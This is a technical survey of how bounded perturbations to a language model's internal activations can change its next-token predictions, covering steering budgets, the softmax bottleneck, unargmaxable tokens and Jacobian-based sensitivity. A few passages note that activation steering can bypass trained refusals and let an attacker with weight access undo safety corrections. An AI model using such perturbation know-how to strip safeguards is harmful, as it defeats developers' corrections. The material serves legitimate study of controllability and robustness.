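# Reachable outputs of language models under bounded internal perturbations

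## What does it mean for an output to be reachable?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of intermediate vectors, called activations. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can alter the activations during this computation, which changes the prediction. Researchers study reachability to find out which predictions, tokens and behaviours such alterations can produce, given a text and a limit on the size of the alteration. Developers care because they alter activations to correct a model's behaviour, and an attacker with the same access could undo the correction.

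### From a token to a probability

Take the text "The capital of France is". The model looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector of d numbers, where d is often a few thousand. The vector at the last position, for "is", starts the residual stream there, the running activation to which every layer adds its output. *Selective Steering* (2026) and Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write one layer in the same two steps, with h for the activation on entry and h′ for the activation on exit:

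a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h′ = a + MLP(Norm(a))

Attention carries information between positions, which is how "France" can influence the vector at "is". The MLP, a small network, works on each position separately. Norm rescales the vector to a standard size before each of these two steps. Both steps add to the stream without overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 10 is still present at layer 11, along with whatever the later layers add in response.

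After the last layer the model normalises the activation once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The result is one raw score per token, the logit z. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random draw (sampling). The model appends it to the text and runs again.

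Two measures recur from here on. The Euclidean norm ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so the vector (3, 4) has norm 5. Small changes add up in high dimensions: shifting each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.1 makes a vector of norm 6.4. The KL divergence compares two probability distributions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

If q assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" while p assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping q and p gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *MuonIO* (2026), a paper on training the output layer, instead uses total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is 0.4 in this example.

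### The reachable set

Write x for the context, δ for a vector that someone adds to the residual stream, and p(· | x, δ) for the next-token distribution that results. The reachable set is

R_ε(x) = { p(· | x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

and ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of zero the set holds only the model's ordinary prediction. A larger budget can add members and never removes any.

As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has only "yes" and "no", the logit of "yes" leads by 2, and perturbations within the budget can change that lead by any amount up to 3 in either direction. The lead can then take any value from −1 to 5, so the reachable set is every probability of "yes" from 0.27 to 0.993. Without a perturbation, that probability is 0.88. Some permitted perturbations make "no" the more probable token, but none can raise its probability to 0.9.

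The reachable set has no gaps in real models either, because the network's output varies continuously with its activations. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring how controllable a generative model is in dialogue, points out that prompts, by contrast, can reach only a countable set of outputs because they are discrete strings.

Reachability is defined for a single context. A set of outputs is controllable if every output in it is reachable from every starting context, and the perturbation can differ between contexts. A steering vector must meet a stricter condition. A developer computes it once and adds it to the activations whatever the user writes, so the same δ must work in every context. A set of outputs can therefore be controllable even if no single steering vector reaches any of them from all contexts.

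We can also fix a target and ask for the smallest budget that reaches it. This budget can be computed exactly when the target is defined by a linear function of an activation. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) takes a linear reading of an activation h, ζ = w·h + b, which might track toxicity, and finds the shortest vector that moves ζ into a permitted band when added to h. That vector is parallel to w, and its length is the distance from ζ to the band divided by ‖w‖. This result covers only the reading at that layer, and the effect on the output depends on all the layers above.

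### What has to be stated along with ε

A budget of 10 means nothing until several other choices are on the table, and published work makes them in very different ways.

The layer matters because activations grow with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that their norm rises exponentially in every model tested. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at "layer 31". That model has only 16 layers, so there is a labelling error somewhere and the figures are only a rough scale. By these figures, a perturbation of norm 10 is slightly larger than the mean activation norm at the bottom of the network and about 1% of it at the top. For methods that perturb all layers at once, one must also specify whether ε limits each layer's perturbation or their total.

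Token positions matter at least as much. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the multiplier on steering vectors until most outputs became incoherent. For a Llama model, this happened at a multiplier of 3 when they added the vector to every token, 5 when they added it to every prompt token, and 80 when they added it only to the last prompt token. For a Gemma model, the multipliers were 3, 5 and 50. Adding the vector only to generated tokens also took 80 for Llama and 50 for Gemma, but the answers were at most 32 tokens long, and longer ones might become incoherent at lower multipliers. A multiplier of 20 is therefore far more than enough to make most outputs incoherent when every token receives the vector, but far too small when only the last prompt token does.

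When the model writes more than one token, the perturbation can stay constant or change from step to step. A constant vector has only d adjustable numbers for the whole answer, while a new vector at each of K steps has K × d. If the limit is the same at every step, changing vectors can reach everything a constant vector can, and usually more. Control engineers distinguish open-loop inputs, which are fixed in advance, from closed-loop inputs, which depend on the current state. Skifstad and colleagues compute a closed-loop perturbation at each layer from the gap between the current activation and a target value. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) keeps the directions fixed and learns a gate that sets their strength from the current activation. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) keeps both vector and strength fixed, but adds the vector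 only at a random fraction of positions. Uniform strength may be a poor fit to how models work, because *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that the activation shifts caused by an instruction in the prompt vary considerably in size between token positions.

The norm determines which perturbations count as equally large. A Euclidean limit allows a perturbation to change a single coordinate by the full limit. The maximum norm limits each coordinate separately, so a limit of 0.1 allows perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 6.4 when d is 4,096.

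Last, the budget can be absolute or relative to the activation's norm. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that researchers usually report strengths in raw units, which are not comparable across models because larger models have larger activations. A relative budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖h‖, removes most of this problem. For ε below 1, a perturbation within this budget can rotate the activation by at most arcsin ε, which is about 6° at ε = 0.1 and 30° at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, it can cancel the activation. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models that reason at length before they answer, adds a vector as long as the activation (ε = 1) on its smallest model. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, also scale the strength to the norm of each token's activation.

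| Work | Layer | Token positions | Over time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VERS* | one, about 70% of the way through | paragraph breaks in the reasoning, from the 256th generated token (smallest model) | fixed direction | equal to the activation's norm (smallest model) |
| Xenos and colleagues | one | each token during generation | fixed direction | a fraction of each token's norm |
| Gao and colleagues | one | four variants | constant vector | a raw multiple of the vector |
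| Skifstad and colleagues | all | the last | recomputed from the activation | a penalty on size, no cap |

All four try particular directions rather than exploring a whole reachable set. A success proves that one output is reachable at that strength, but a failure doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, since another direction at the same strength might have worked.

### Four kinds of target

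"Reaching an output" can mean at least four things, and results about one do not carry over to the others.

The strictest target is an exact distribution, which requires p(· | x, δ) to equal a given q for every token in the vocabulary. Hardly any application needs this, but it is the simplest case to treat mathematically.

Reachability with a tolerance requires only that some perturbation bring the prediction within a chosen KL divergence of q. In the toy case above, "no" at 0.9 is not exactly reachable, but the nearest reachable distribution is at a divergence of 0.09, so the target is reachable with a tolerance of 0.1. Replacing "some" with "every" gives the definition of robustness. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) studies when a prediction stays within a KL tolerance of its target under all perturbations up to a given norm. An attacker looks for one perturbation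 that moves the prediction outside the tolerated region, and a robustness guarantee means that none exists.

A third target is the most probable token. A token is argmax-reachable if some perturbation within the budget raises its logit above all others. Greedy decoding then outputs that token, regardless of how probability is distributed among the rest. The relevant quantity is the margin, the gap between the leading logit and the candidate token's logit.

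In practice, people are mostly interested in a model's behaviour, such as whether an answer is polite or whether the model refuses a request. Measuring behaviour requires a function that takes a finished text and returns a score, which Cheng and colleagues call a readout map. It can be as simple as the length of the output string or as complex as a neural network that rates formality. For continuous scores, they accept any value within a set margin of the target. Many different texts can have the same score, so a behaviour can be reachable even when a particular wording is not. However, reachability then depends on the scorer. If a formality rater gives a text the target score, the perturbation that produced it has reached the target by this definition, even if a human reader would rate the text differently.

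For all four, reachability should depend on how probable the output is, not only on whether it is possible. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability as long as the logits are finite, so plain sampling can produce any sequence of tokens without a perturbation, though decoding rules that discard unlikely tokens may not. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in its definition of controllability for language models. It counts an output as reachable only if its probability is at least a threshold θ, and controllability requires θ close to 1. Without a threshold, a sentence of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.01 each would count as reachable, even though its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ and nobody will ever see it. A perturbation therefore has to make the output more probable. For example, to raise one token's probability from one in a million to one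 half, it must increase that token's log-odds by 13.8.

### Where the question comes from

The term "reachable" comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies systems with a state, an input and a rule for the next state. For example, the positions that a spacecraft can reach with limited thrust form its reachable set, which its designers want to know before they choose a flight path. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the link between control and artificial intelligence to the cybernetics of the 1940s. Control theory was applied to the controllability of language models only recently. Soatto and colleagues believed their 2023 paper was the first to do so, and they treated the prompt as the input. Amo Alonso and Pavone instead apply the input inside the network, treating each layer as a time step, the activation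 as the state and the added vector as the control.

The idea of a small budget also comes from the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. Its attacker may shift every coordinate of every token embedding by a fixed amount, and its classifier reads the tokens one after another through a linear recurrence. Because the recurrence is linear, the reachable set of logits is an interval that can be computed exactly, as in the toy case. At each step, the recurrence multiplies the width so far by a constant, the norm of its transition matrix, before adding the effect of the next token's perturbation. Transformers are not linear, and their reachable sets have no such simple form.

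In activation steering, researchers typically average a model's activations over texts that show some trait, subtract the average over texts that do not, and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes. But *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found few theoretical accounts of how next-token probabilities change with the strength of the vector.

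The definition of R_ε(x) does not specify who chooses δ. Xenos and colleagues cite work in which steering bypasses a model's trained refusals and other work in which it strengthens them. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) similarly notes that research on controllability exposes new attack surfaces and also suggests defensive controllers. A large reachable set is therefore useful to both developers and adversaries, as long as they can write to the activations. Users who can only send text are in a different position, since *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can. A developer needs controllability, because they want good behaviour in every context, and they also want the text to stay fluent. An adversary may want only one harmful answer from one context, which requires only reachability.

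## Which distributions can the output layer produce, and at what budget?

These questions have exact answers at the last layer, because after it the model only normalises the activation, multiplies it by the output matrix W and applies softmax. The logit of token i is z_i = w_i·h, where h is the activation after normalisation (the final state) and w_i is the row of W for token i. Adding δ to the final state therefore changes that logit by exactly w_i·δ. A perturbation at an inner layer also passes through every later layer, so its effect is much harder to work out.

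### More tokens than dimensions

The final state h has d coordinates, and the vocabulary has V tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives typical ranges of 1,024 to 16,384 for d and 50,000 to 300,000 for V. A distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but the output layer computes them all from the d coordinates of h. The distributions it can produce therefore form a surface of at most d dimensions in a space of V − 1 dimensions, and almost every distribution lies off that surface. A larger budget doesn't make those distributions reachable, because the surface already includes the predictions for every possible h. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

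*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives the example of a model with hidden size d = 1 and a vocabulary of three tokens. The possible distributions over three tokens form a triangle, but the model can produce only those on a single curve inside it.

The same limit applies across contexts. If we stack the logits for many contexts into a matrix, one context per row, its rank is at most d. The matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most d + 1, because log-softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row. If the true log-probabilities of a language span more than d + 1 dimensions, no model with this output layer can match them all.

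How much the hidden dimension limits the output depends on the target distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most probable token its correct probability, to any precision, for any vocabulary size V. One way to see why is to place the rows of W at different points on a circle. A state that points at one row makes that row's token the most probable, and lengthening the state raises the token's probability from 1/V towards 1. The target's most probable token has a probability of at least 1/V, so some length gives the right value.

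That proof lets us choose W, but anyone who perturbs a trained model has to take W as it is. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) comes closer to this case. It shows that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for rather large m, and derives upper limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* shows that, with random output weights, a final state with on the order of k·ln(V/k) dimensions can represent every uniform distribution over k tokens in a way that is robust to perturbations. For 10 tokens out of 100,000, that is about 92 dimensions times a constant. The bottleneck thus mostly restricts the long tail of unlikely tokens.

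It also causes side effects. The logit change that raises a chosen token's probability fastest increases that token's logit and lowers each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. Godey and Artzi measured how much of this ideal change a change in h can produce, taking the token that actually came next in web text as the target. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, the part that no change in h can produce had 95–99% of the ideal change's norm. The part that a change in h can produce had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.3 with the ideal change, and more of it fell on improbable tokens. A perturbation that promotes one token therefore disturbs many other logits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which optimises steering vectors just before the output layer, likewise notes that these vectors generally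 cannot produce the ideal distribution for their objective.

### The budget for a new leading token

Suppose token j leads and we want token i to catch up. The margin is z_j − z_i = (w_j − w_i)·h. A perturbation δ reduces it by (w_i − w_j)·δ, which is at most ‖w_i − w_j‖·‖δ‖, with equality when δ points along w_i − w_j. The smallest budget that produces a tie is therefore

ε_ij = (z_j − z_i) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

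Because of the denominator, the runner-up is not always the token that takes the smallest perturbation to promote. If two tokens have the same logit, the one whose row is further from the leader's row needs the smaller perturbation.

A tie with the current leader may not be enough, because a third token can overtake both along the way. For token i to come out on top, the perturbation has to satisfy one condition per rival:

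minimise ‖δ‖² subject to (w_i − w_k)·(h + δ) ≥ 0 for every k ≠ i

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and solvers can find its exact minimum. Each constraint restricts the state to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The answer is the distance from h to the region where all these half-spaces overlap. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) searches for a point in such a region with a simpler method, which repeatedly picks a violated constraint at random and projects the state onto its half-space. The chosen token leads in the resulting state, but that state may not be the nearest one to h.

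Here is an example with d = 2, four tokens and no normalisation. The starting state is h = (1, 0).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Budget to tie with A | State at the tie | In the lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 71.0% | – | – | – |
| B | (0, 2) | 0 | 9.6% | 0.707 | (0.5, 0.5) | A and B |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.949 | (0.1, 0.3) | B |
| D | (−1, −1) | −1 | 3.5% | 0.949 | (0.1, −0.3) | A and D |

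B starts behind C but needs a smaller budget to catch up with A, because its row is farther from A's (2.83, compared with 1.58 for C). Any budget above 0.707 lets B lead alone, and any budget above 0.949 lets D lead alone. A perturbation of size 0.949 can also bring C level with A, but B is then ahead of both.

### Tokens that can never lead

No budget would help C. Its row lies inside the triangle formed by the other three rows, and it is a weighted average of them:

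w_C = 0.375·w_A + 0.375·w_B + 0.25·w_D

The logit of C is then a weighted average of the other logits, with the same weights for every h, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. C can at best tie with the other three tokens, which happens at h = (0, 0), where every token has a probability of 25%.

C's probability also has a ceiling. Write g_k = z_k − z_C for the gap between each other token and C, and λ_k for the weights 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. Then p_C = 1 / (1 + Σ_k exp(g_k)), and the weighted sum of the gaps, Σ_k λ_k g_k, is always zero. By Jensen's inequality, Σ_k exp(g_k) is at least exp(H), where H = −Σ_k λ_k ln λ_k is the entropy of the weights. It follows that

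p_C ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(H))

Here H is 1.082, so C's probability cannot exceed about 25.3%. C reaches this maximum near h = (0.10, 0.10), at a budget of 0.90, where A and B have 28% each.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens unargmaxable and illustrate them with a similar picture of four classes in two dimensions. They also find that a two-dimensional state can produce only 12 of the 24 possible orders of probability for four tokens.

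Earlier research had found evidence of unargmaxable tokens in small language models. To find out whether larger models have them too, Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models in two stages. For each token, a fast search starts from a state equal to the token's own row. If another token scores highest there, the search reflects the state across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again, up to 2,500 times. If the original token still never scores highest, a linear program determines exactly whether any state with coordinates between −100 and 100 would make it do so.

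None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models had at least one, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models released by a Helsinki group. The unargmaxable tokens were rare, mostly single characters and garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and a capitalised Russian form of "preliminary", and the translation model could spell those words in other ways.

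The Helsinki models add a fixed bias to each logit. With a bias, the region of hidden states where a token has the highest logit can be bounded, so the length of the hidden state matters as well as its direction. But 107 translation models from two other groups also have a bias, and none had an unargmaxable token.

Unargmaxable tokens are unlikely in high dimensions, because a point there is seldom surrounded by others on all sides. For a random matrix with 10,000 rows, Grivas and colleagues do not expect any once the dimension d exceeds about 30.

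There is little later work, but it is consistent with this result. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and found no unargmaxable tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains how an outsider could run such a check on a closed model by using its returned outputs to reconstruct the set of logits it can produce. This set is enough to identify the unargmaxable tokens without access to W. The nine language models in the two checks are all small by 2026 standards, but anyone could run the test on a current model with public weights.

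### What the final normalisation changes

So far h could have any length. Real models normalise the activation just before the output matrix, usually with RMSNorm. For an activation x before this step,

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(c + mean of the squared coordinates of x)

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of c, the result always has norm √d, whatever the length of x. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor γ and, in some architectures, adds a learned shift.

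*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the resulting geometry. Normalised activations lie on a sphere. The learned factors and the output matrix stretch and rotate it, so the logits lie on the surface of a d-dimensional ellipse. Because c is positive, real outputs fall very slightly inside that surface.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the result on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the linear constraints of the others, leaving the ellipse as the only way to tell the models apart. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse. The test could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

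When the norm is fixed, we can no longer push a token's probability towards 100% by making the state larger. In the four-token example without normalisation, a large enough budget brings B's probability as close to 100% as we like. If every state must have norm √2, as RMSNorm requires for d = 2, B's probability peaks at about 86%. In a real model, the maximum depends on the lengths of the rows and on γ.

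Normalisation also sets a natural scale for the budget, ‖x‖, because it keeps only the direction of x. If we add δ to x before the final normalisation, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the possible values of x + δ fill a ball of radius ε around x. When ε < ‖x‖, the largest rotation takes x to the direction of a line from the origin tangent to this ball. The tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the largest rotation is arcsin(ε/‖x‖). For d = 4,096 and ε/‖x‖ = 0.1, this rotation is 5.7° and moves the normalised activation by about 6.4, compared with its norm of 64.

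Just below ε = ‖x‖, the perturbation can reach almost any direction within 90° of x, which is half the sphere. Just above it, the ball contains the origin and therefore a short vector in every direction, which normalisation stretches to full length. The perturbation can then reach the whole ellipse, and increasing the budget further adds practically nothing. The constant c matters only when δ almost cancels x, and the logits then fall well inside the ellipse.

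The formula for a tie survives normalisation if the model adds no shift or bias. The order of the logits then depends only on the direction of x, so we can measure the distance from x itself to the boundary between two tokens. In relative terms,

ε_ij / ‖x‖ = (z_j − z_i) / (√d · ‖γ⊙(w_i − w_j)‖)

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. For instance, if d is 4,096, the margin is 5 and the scaled rows are a distance of 1 apart, the required perturbation is 5/64, or about 8% of the activation's norm. In such a model, any token that can lead at all can do so with a budget barely above ‖x‖.

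### From logit shifts to KL divergence

A change of leader says little about how far the rest of the distribution has moved. KL divergence does, and it has a simple upper bound. Let z be the original logits, z + Δz the perturbed ones, and p and p̃ the corresponding distributions. Then

KL(p‖p̃) ≤ ¼‖Δz‖²

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, derive it in order to choose the strength of a steering vector. The starting point is the function G(z) = ln Σ_i exp(z_i), whose gradient is the vector of probabilities p. Writing out the divergence gives

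KL(p‖p̃) = G(z + Δz) − G(z) − p·Δz

which is the error of a straight-line approximation to G. The error depends on the curvature of G between the two points, and the matrix of second derivatives is diag(p) − pp^T, the softmax covariance. Multiplied by Δz on both sides, this matrix gives the variance of the logit shift when we draw a token at random from p.

If the largest and smallest shifts differ by R, the variance is at most R²/4. Since R² is at most 2‖Δz‖², the variance is at most ½‖Δz‖², so no eigenvalue of the covariance matrix exceeds ½. The error formula for a straight-line approximation multiplies this bound by ½, which gives ¼.

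In the example, the perturbation that makes B tie with A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 1, so ‖Δz‖² is 2 and the bound is 0.5, while the true divergence is 0.28. The bound is almost exact when two equally probable tokens hold nearly all the probability and a small shift moves their logits in opposite directions.

The bound KL ≤ ‖Δz‖²/4 can be very loose for a large vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 logits each move by 0.1, some up and some down. Then ‖Δz‖² is 1,000 and the bound is 250. Stopping the derivation one step earlier gives KL ≤ R²/8, where R is the largest difference between any two logit shifts. Here R is 0.2, so this bound is 0.005. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but can make ‖Δz‖, and therefore the first bound, arbitrarily large. For small perturbations, Entesari and colleagues use half the variance of the logit shift, which is accurate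 near zero but is not an upper bound for larger shifts.

The bound also sets a minimum budget for reaching a given divergence. Let σ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A perturbation of the final state with norm ε shifts the logits by at most σε, so the divergence is at most ¼σ²ε², and reaching a divergence of κ requires a budget of at least 2√κ/σ. In the example σ is 2.55, so no perturbation with a norm below 0.41 can produce a divergence of 0.28.

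### A measured safety margin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure of how much disturbance a prediction can take, the Token Constraint Bound. They ask how far the final state can move before the vector of probabilities changes by more than a chosen tolerance τ in Euclidean norm. Their answer uses the Jacobian J of the probabilities with respect to h:

TCB = τ / ‖J‖_F, with ‖J‖_F² = Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²

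Here ‖J‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and μ = Σ_i p_i w_i is the probability-weighted average row. The formula for ‖J‖_F is exact. TCB is large when the probable tokens have rows close to μ, or when one token has nearly all the probability.

The TCB is only a first-order estimate, because J describes the slope at h and the slope changes as the state moves. Liu and colleagues also set τ to 1.0 in all their experiments, which allows an almost complete change of prediction, since two probability distributions can differ by at most √2 in this norm. In the four-token example, the TCB at h = (1, 0) is 1.98, but a perturbation of 0.707 is enough to make B as likely as A. TCB values are therefore useful for comparing predictions, but not for measuring the distance to a different output.

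Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B confirm that what the TCB correlates with depends on the prompts. On 360 prompts where the model was confident, the TCB had a correlation of 0.62 with the margin between the top two tokens. On 309 more varied prompts, that correlation was −0.40, so a higher TCB tended to go with a closer runner-up. The TCB instead followed the flatness of the distribution, with a correlation of 0.95. This makes sense for a measure of total change in probability, since the top token of a flat distribution can change while the probabilities hardly move.

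For very confident predictions, the TCB errs in the opposite direction. As one token's probability approaches 1, the slope of softmax approaches zero and the TCB grows without limit. In one test on a maths problem, it reached 49,450 with a logit margin of 11.29. By the margin formula, the runner-up could be that far from taking the lead only if its row in W were within about 0.0002 of the leader's. The exact distance to a change of leader is the smallest ε_ij over all rivals, which can be computed from just the logits and the distances between rows.

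The answer in that test was also wrong. In another version of the same problem, Liu and colleagues added the irrelevant remark that the worker works seven days a week. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while the TCB rose from 8.2 to 47.0. A prediction can therefore resist perturbation and still be wrong, and fixing such an answer may take a larger perturbation.

Still, the TCB seems related to robustness to changes in the text. When Liu and colleagues refined prompts for both accuracy and a high TCB, worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt was 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the correct answer as probable as possible and 25% for the original prompts.

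## How far does a small perturbation at an inner layer move the prediction?

For a small enough perturbation, the change in the prediction grows with the square of the budget, and a single matrix determines how fast. That matrix combines how strongly the later layers stretch the perturbation with how sensitive the output layer is to the resulting change in its input.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

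We write h_ℓ for the activation at layer ℓ and, as before, h for the final state. The layers in between map h_ℓ to h. Because any smooth function is nearly linear over short distances, adding a small δ to h_ℓ changes h by about Jδ, where J is the d × d Jacobian of this map. The entry of J in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of h changes with coordinate j of h_ℓ. By the chain rule, J is the product of the Jacobians of the separate layers.

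The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ shows that J rotates a vector, stretches it along perpendicular axes by the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and rotates it again. J therefore turns the ball of all perturbations with norm up to ε into an ellipsoid with semi-axes εσ₁, εσ₂ and so on.

With J = diag(1.2, 0.5), for instance, a disc of radius 0.1 becomes an ellipse with semi-axes 0.12 and 0.05. Sixteen such layers would multiply the first coordinate by 18.5 and the second by 0.000015, so mild differences within a layer can become enormous across a network. To compare networks of different depth, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) converts each singular value σ across T layers into a growth rate per layer, ln(σ)/T. The rates in this example are 0.18 and −0.69.

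### Stretching in real models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. A Jacobian's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. In Llama, it is about a million in each of the first five layers, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and returns to between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve.

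They then multiplied the layers' Jacobians together and measured the effective rank of the product, which is the number of directions weighted by their squared singular values. A Jacobian that stretches ten directions equally and flattens all the others has an effective rank of 10. For Llama, the effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone but 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 dimensions. Across all layers, Gemma's is 5.9 and OLMo's is about 42. OLMo's was about 326 before training, so most of the narrowing comes from training.

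Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" in Llama. The other directions still affect the output, but much more weakly than the leading few. A larger perturbation can compensate for this weakness as long as the linear approximation holds.

A layer's Jacobian can stretch a perturbation much more than its eigenvalues suggest. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has 0.5 as its only eigenvalue, yet it stretches one direction about tenfold. Mathematicians call such matrices non-normal. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part of every layer's Jacobian in Llama and kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank of the Jacobians' product rose from 7.1 to 45.4. Doubling that part lowered it to 2.5.

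J also depends on the text, which matters for steering vectors. Suppose J doubles a vector in one context, and doubles it and reverses its sign in another. The average Jacobian then maps that vector to zero, although a perturbation along it has a large effect in both. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual Jacobians from the middle layer to the last with their average, in four open models and on text that included encyclopedia articles, code and news. The singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the individual Jacobians.

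They prove that the largest singular value of the average is the maximum, over all input directions, of a product of three factors: the average size of the response, its steadiness over the following token positions (which the perturbation also affects through attention), and its similarity across contexts. An attack on a single context needs only a large response, but a steering vector for every context also needs the response to be similar across contexts.

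Jacobians differ less between texts when they cover a single layer than when they cover many. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B by the output directions that each one stretches most, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. For unrelated texts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. For texts about the same concept, it was about 0.5 in the middle layers. These results do not contradict those of Ostrow and colleagues, because small differences in each layer can add up over many layers.

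### From the final state to the KL divergence

A shift Δh of the final state changes the logits by WΔh, and for small shifts the KL divergence is about half the variance of that logit shift, as at the last layer. In terms of Δh, this is

KL ≈ ½ Δhᵀ H Δh, with H = Σ_i p_i (w_i − μ)(w_i − μ)ᵀ

where μ is again the probability-weighted average row of W. H is the Fisher information matrix of the output layer. It is large in directions that separate probable tokens from one another. There is no first-order term, because the divergence is zero without a perturbation and can never be negative.

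Substituting Δh ≈ Jδ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, with G = Jᵀ H J

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, call the matrix G the pullback Fisher metric, because J carries the output layer's sensitivity back to layer ℓ. (It has nothing to do with the function G(z) behind the KL bound for the last layer.) The perturbation of norm ε that moves the prediction most points along the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and produces

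largest KL ≈ ½ ε² λ_max(G)

Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the largest divergence.

In the four-token example, the eigenvalues of H are 0.92 and 0.26, so a perturbation of norm 0.1 at the last layer can cause a divergence of up to about 0.0046. If one layer with J = diag(1.2, 0.5) is added below it, the eigenvalues of G are 1.14 and 0.075, and the largest divergence for the same norm is about 0.0057. The ratio between the two eigenvalues grows from 3.5 to 15.

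A random perturbation moves the prediction far less than the most effective one of the same size. Averaged over all directions, the divergence is ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue of G. The best direction exceeds this average by a factor of λ_max divided by the mean eigenvalue, which is at least d divided by the effective rank of G. Wang and colleagues computed the full spectrum of G for GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, and found a median effective rank of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. The best direction is therefore at least 42 times as effective as an average one at layer 3, and at least about 6 times as effective at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found effective ranks between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, which would make the factor several hundred or more. However, these effective ranks cover only the 50 leading directions that their approximation keeps, and would be higher if the eigenvalues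 of the remaining directions had a large sum.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent results from a direct test on ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It derives the same matrix for perturbations at all token positions at once. At almost every layer, perturbing activations along the matrix's leading eigenvectors changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more than perturbations of the same norm at right angles to them. The gap usually widened towards the output.

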